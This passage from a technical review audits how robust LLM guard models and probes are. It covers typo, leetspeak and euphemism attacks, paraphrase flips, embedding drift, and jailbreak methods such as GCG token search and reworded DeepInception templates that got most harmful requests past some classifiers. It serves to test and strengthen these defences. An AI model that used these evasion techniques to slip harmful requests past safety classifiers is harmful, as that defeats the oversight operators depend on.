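In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of attacks and accepts ε = 0.05. The measured success rate of one attack on Llama 2 falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 in each copy. At least six changes land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so a is at least 0.93. They recommend ten copies, so the model has to generate ten replies for every prompt. By their formula, three copies would stop about 98% of attacks.

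This depends on how well existing attacks survived random changes, so it isn't a certificate in the same sense as the others. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who can't adapt to the changes within a run. They also report that PAIR, an attack that rewrites prompts in natural language, would need a larger k than the suffix attack in their example.

The fitted success rate also does not establish the assumption, because it is an average over many suffixes and the formula requires the limit ε to hold for the particular suffix in the prompt. Suppose 5% of suffixes still work after any number of character changes and the rest fail once six or more characters are changed. The average success rate is then 5% from k = 6 onwards, as in the example, but SmoothLLM never stops that 5% of suffixes, however many copies it makes.

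## Tests that change the text or the model's internal representation

Certificates for text cover narrow kinds of change, and most apply to a smoothed or wrapped classifier that the operator may not run. An auditor can test the deployed classifier directly by altering an input, rerunning the classifier and checking whether the verdict flips at the operator's threshold. The alteration can be a typo, a complete rewording or a shift in the activations that a probe uses. The auditor only compares two verdicts, so saturated probabilities and masked gradients can't distort the result.

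### Typos, disguised words and euphemisms

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models, plus the general-purpose LLM Mistral 7B with two prompts. They started from 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 harmless ones. A program picked out the keywords in each request and either put one of five kinds of typo in each keyword or disguised the keywords in one of six ways, such as dropping the vowels. Bassani and Sanchez also rewrote the harmful requests as euphemisms by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

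The table gives percentages for five of the models. Under "worst typo", a harmful request counts as missed if the model missed it with any of the five kinds of typo. "Worst disguise" applies the same rule to the disguises. Leetspeak, one of the disguises, replaces letters with similar-looking characters.

| Guard model | Harmful, missed: unchanged | Worst typo | Worst disguise | Euphemisms | Harmless, flagged: wrong letters | Harmless, flagged: leetspeak |
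|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 62 | 99 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 27 | 92 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 8 | 50 | 65 | 50 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1 | 20 | 32 | 32 | 2 | 21 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 0 | 3 |

Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for 56% of guard-model downloads from Hugging Face by February 2025. Each kind of typo on its own got between 6% and 13% of harmful requests past it, but an attacker who could choose the best kind for each request succeeded with 20%. An audit that tries only one altered version of each request will therefore understate the risk.

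The Granite Guardian models appear robust only if the test leaves out harmless requests. The smallest model flagged 3% of harmless requests when they were unchanged and 62% when each keyword had one wrong letter, so it seems to treat malformed text as a sign of harm. It also flagged every request written in Morse code, harmful or harmless, while Granite Guardian 3 8B flagged none. Neither model's verdicts on Morse code depended on what the requests meant, but a test that used only harmful requests would give the smallest model a perfect score.

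These miss rates can include requests that the classifier already missed before anyone changed them. ShieldGemma 9B missed 28% of the harmful requests in their original form. To count flips, where the change turns a correct verdict into a miss, an auditor has to record the verdict on the unchanged text and keep only the requests that the classifier got right.

A test can also keep the judged text fixed and change the text around it. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines systems that search a document collection and add the results to the LLM's prompt. The added text flipped 10.9% of guard models' verdicts on users' prompts and 8.4% of their verdicts on replies. For prompts, 72% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. GPT-oss-20B was the second most robust model on prompts but the least robust on replies, so an auditor should test each use separately.

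### Prompts from outside the public collections

A guard model may do well on a public test set because its developers trained it on similar prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models for this using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into a company's vendor database.

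Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Llama Guard 3 8B's fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

However, about 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones, so a model that lets nearly everything through, such as Llama Guard 3 8B, will score much worse on the new set even if it is no worse at detecting harm. Young's totals imply that Llama Guard caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and about 19% of the harmful new ones, so the larger share of harmful prompts explains most of its fall in score. For Qwen3Guard, the totals imply that the detection rate fell from about 91% to about 30%, so the larger share explains almost none of its fall in score.

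Qwen3Guard's drop is far larger than the margin of error, which is about 8 percentage points with 145 prompts. The cause is less clear. Young suspects that Qwen3Guard's training data included the public prompts, but acknowledges that the gap doesn't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them in styles expected to work. Some of the labels are debatable too. One prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless.

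This is a test of generalisation, not a flip test, because the new prompts aren't altered versions of the public ones. But it revealed two practical problems that also affect flip tests.

Some guard models don't always return a verdict. Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of judging it in 13.6% of cases, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B did so in 11.1%. Granite Guardian blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and let through 12.5%, so for the remaining 38% it presumably gave no verdict that Young's software recognised. Whether an auditor should count those cases as failures depends on what the deployed system does when it gets no verdict.

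The instructions around the prompt can also affect a classifier's accuracy. ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven instruction templates, while Qwen3Guard's stayed within one percentage point. An audit that uses a different template from the deployed classifier could therefore provide very little information about how that classifier behaves.

### Probes that react to phrasing

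Some probes generalise even worse. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the last-layer activations of seven LLMs to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench.

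To test what the probes had learned, the team used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its phrasing, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The new prompts were harmless, but probes on three LLMs still flagged 63% to 92% of them. When GPT-4o reworded these prompts to remove the typical phrasing, the probes' accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections.

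An audit therefore needs to test both rewordings of a harmful prompt, which should not change the verdict, and edits that remove the harm, which should change it. A probe that reacts to phrasing could keep its verdict through hundreds of typos and have a large robust radius at every test prompt, yet still flag a harmless prompt such as a bread recipe.

The weakness persisted with other layers and other types of classifier, so Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that it is inherent to probing. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because their training data contained no harmless prompts phrased like the harmful ones, and a probe could therefore separate the two classes by phrasing alone. An obvious next experiment would be to add the bread-style prompts to the training data. When asked directly, the LLMs classified prompts as harmful or harmless with at least 96.5% accuracy on every collection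 the team tried, so the models do contain information that a better probe could use.

### Rewording the same reply

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) ran the most direct test of rewording, on six guard models that judge an LLM's replies. A small LLM, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote paraphrases of each reply and then removed those it judged to have changed the meaning. In one example, a guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, below the threshold of 0.5.

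They also fine-tuned the guard models to be more consistent. The table gives the percentage of replies for which at least one paraphrase got the opposite verdict:

| Guard model | Flagged replies, before | Flagged replies, after | Passed replies, before | Passed replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5 | 36.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4 | 46.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
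| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7 | 65.4 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6 | 33.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4 | 35.7 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Most flagged replies have at least one paraphrase that the classifier would not have flagged. This share rises with the number of paraphrases per reply, so it can be high even when each paraphrase is unlikely to flip the decision. If every paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of flipping it, about 65% of replies with ten paraphrases would show at least one flip.

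The groups of flagged replies may also be small. The exact figure for Llama Guard 3 8B is 59.09%, which could come from as few as 22 replies (13 of 22). In that case, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 36% to 79%.

The training sets one target score for each group of paraphrases and moves all their scores towards it. Using the mean as the target greatly reduced flips, but accuracy on human-labelled replies fell. Part of the reduction came from pushing scores towards "safe", since a classifier that gives everything the same verdict never flips. Pinneri and Louizos therefore compute the target from the logits and choose a low percentile when a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest. With this target, accuracy rose by between one and three percentage points for five of the six models. Flips fell for flagged replies in all six models, but rose for passed replies in five.

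More consistent verdicts did not always come with better-calibrated probabilities. Calibration error fell for the Llama Guard and ShieldGemma models. The largest drop was for Llama Guard 3 1B, from 28.3% to 18.5%. That is a 35% reduction, slightly less than the 40% in the paper's abstract. Calibration error rose from 4.7% to 8.9% and from 8.7% to 12.7% for the two Granite Guardian models, which were much better calibrated to begin with.

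Pinneri and Louizos also report flip rates for groups of replies with similar scores, which are easy to misread. As they explain in their appendix, temperature scaling changed no verdicts and only moved replies from one group to another. This was enough to lower the flip rate from 50% to 3% among the replies they call ambiguous, which ShieldGemma 9B scored between 0.25 and 0.75. Splitting the replies at the decision threshold, as in the table above, avoids this problem.

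The weakest part of the study is its use of an LLM judge to check that paraphrases keep the original meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs the judge called equivalent were actually equivalent. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the judge then identified just 7% of the equivalent pairs. The benchmark is a harder test than the audit because only about a quarter of its pairs are equivalent. If four in five of the audit's candidate paraphrases were genuine, about 96% of those the judge accepted would be genuine.

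A few paraphrases that change the meaning can spoil a flip count, because they are the most likely to flip the verdict. Suppose 4% of paraphrases change the meaning, and half of those flip the verdict, compared with 2% of genuine paraphrases. About half of all flips would then come from the paraphrases that change the meaning. In one published example, rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" moved the safety score from 0.21 to 0.90. Authorised people may enter under the second instruction but not the first, so a different verdict might be reasonable.

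### How to run a paraphrase audit

These problems suggest a procedure:

1. Draw harmful and harmless prompts at random from the kind of traffic the classifier handles. Use the deployed model version, instruction template and threshold.
2. Run each unchanged prompt several times. If the verdict varies without any change to the text, turn off random sampling or measure this variation first.
3. Write the same number of variants for every prompt, using several methods: people, more than one LLM, and simple typos.
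4. Have two people who can't see the scores decide whether each variant keeps the meaning. If there are too many, give them every flip, mixed with a random sample of the variants that didn't flip.
5. Add versions that keep the phrasing but remove the harm, for which the right verdict is "harmless".
6. For every variant, record whether the verdict flipped and what the logit margin was.
7. Report the share of variants that flip, the share of prompts with at least one flip, and the smallest margin for each prompt, with confidence intervals. Keep missed harm and false alarms separate.

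The margins have to be measured in logits because a probability close to 1 may change very little while the logit falls towards the threshold, as in the test of WildGuard with the word "unsafe".

An audit that finds no flips doesn't show that the flip rate is zero. If each trial has a probability p of flipping, n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

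(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor finds no flips in 300 trials, the flip rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a flip. With 100 requests, as in Bassani and Sanchez's tests, the miss rate could be as high as 3% even after a perfect score. One flip in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the flip rate to about 1.6%, and three flips raise it to about 2.6%.

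The trials must be independent, but ten paraphrases of one prompt are not independent of each other. If the classifier recognises the topic easily, its verdict will probably stay the same for all ten. An auditor who writes ten variants for each of 30 prompts has 300 trials, but it is more cautious to count each prompt once. This gives a bound of about 10% on the share of prompts for which at least one of the ten variants flips the verdict. New prompts therefore usually add more information than extra paraphrases of old ones.

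### Shifting the embeddings

A probe can fail on unchanged text if an operator updates the LLM, because the same prompt then produces different activations from those the probe was trained on. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates. They used an LLM to turn each of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into an embedding (here, one vector for the whole comment) scaled to length 1. They trained a linear classifier on some of the embeddings, then tested it, without retraining, on shifted versions of others.

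Sahoo and colleagues report that a drift of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a turn of about one degree, reduced ROC-AUC from 85% to about 50%. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. The researchers conclude that operators must retrain such classifiers at every model update.

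The one-degree figure is wrong for their main type of drift, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.60, compared with 1 for the embedding itself. The study used two other types of drift, and the same σ means something very different for each:

| Type of drift at σ = 0.02 | Length of the shift | Angle |
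|---|---|---|
| Random noise on every coordinate | 0.60 | 31° |
| The same vector added to every embedding | 0.02 | 1.1° |
| Rotation | 0.03 | 1.8° |

Noise of 0.02 is also more than a small change on the classifier's own scale. Before training, the team standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a vector of length 1 with 896 coordinates, the typical size of a coordinate is 1/√896, or about 0.033, and its standard deviation across comments can't typically be larger than that. Noise of 0.02 is therefore at least about 0.6 standard deviations per coordinate. It would be more if the embeddings had a large part in common, because their coordinates would then vary less.

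Even noise of this size shouldn't reduce the classifier to guessing. For a linear classifier with weights w, noise with standard deviation s on every coordinate flips an input with margin m with probability

Φ(−m/(s‖w‖))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The paper's own estimate for σ = 0.02 is that the squared margin is 2.79 times the noise variance. The ratio m/(s‖w‖) is then 1.67, and about 5% of such inputs should flip. The reported accuracy of 51.7% would require far more.

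The collapse is also suspiciously abrupt. According to the paper, ROC-AUC falls by less than 5% at σ = 0.01 but is at chance by σ = 0.028. If the scores in each class are roughly bell-shaped, a classifier that lost so little at 0.01 should still have a ROC-AUC of about 70% at 0.028.

Adding the same vector to every embedding shifts every logit by the same amount, apart from a tiny effect from rescaling the embeddings to length 1. This could sharply reduce accuracy at a fixed threshold, but it barely changes the order of the scores, and ROC-AUC depends only on that order. Yet the paper reports that ROC-AUC fell to about 50% for all three types of drift. Its figures for confident errors are also inconsistent. If 38.4% of all test comments were confident errors and accuracy was 51.7%, then about 80% of the errors were confident, not the 72% reported.

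The experiment as described therefore shouldn't have produced the reported results, and the code may have done something different from the description. Until someone reproduces the results, auditors shouldn't treat 0.02 as a danger level. The claim that instruction-tuned LLMs are harder to safeguard is also weak, because the study compared a 0.6-billion-parameter base model with a 4-billion-parameter tuned model.

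The warning about confidence is more plausible. Random noise can push a logit well past the threshold to the other side, so a classifier can make many more errors while its average confidence barely changes. An operator who monitors only average confidence could miss these errors and would need labelled examples to detect them.

Sahoo and colleagues list the size of drift in real updates as an open question. An auditor can measure the effect of a particular update by running the same labelled prompts through the old and new LLMs, applying the unchanged probe to both sets of activations, and counting the prompts whose classification flips at the deployed threshold. For the remaining prompts, comparing the change in logit with the prompt's margin shows how close each came to flipping. If only simulated noise is available, the auditor should state its size in standard deviations of each feature,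 since σ alone means little without the feature's scale.

### Changes that nobody thought of

All these tests sample changes that someone thought of, and the 3/n bound covers only changes drawn in the same way. A flip proves a weakness, but finding no flips is little evidence about other kinds of change and doesn't rule out flips from the same kind. If 1% of rewordings flip the verdict, an attacker who tries 100 independent ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one that does.

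A classifier that withstands one change to the text can fail on a slightly different one. Bassani and Sanchez tried attacks including DeepInception, a published jailbreak template that places a request inside layers of fiction. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed none of the harmful requests in any of the template's five versions, but it also flagged every harmless request. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template and kept its logic, the classifier missed 98% of the harmful requests if the attacker could choose the version. They suspect that the developers had trained the classifier on the original template.

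Searching for a change that flips the classifier's decision is also far more effective than sampling changes. Granite Guardian 3.1 8B missed 5% of harmful requests with the worst typo. It missed 13% when Bassani and Sanchez used GCG, the gradient-guided token search, to choose one extra token, and 98% when they used it to choose four. Across all 15 models, adding one token chosen by GCG raised the average miss rate from about 7% to 44.5%.

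New threats also keep appearing after deployment. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026, after training it on about 200,000 examples. From April to June, monitoring of live traffic revealed threats that the model had missed. The six that the team selected for study include requests rewritten in classical Chinese, requests disguised with mathematical symbols, and requests for help with gambling, a category of harm the model hadn't covered.

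Attackers can also adapt to a specific defence. In a 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 published defences they tested by tailoring their attack searches to each one.
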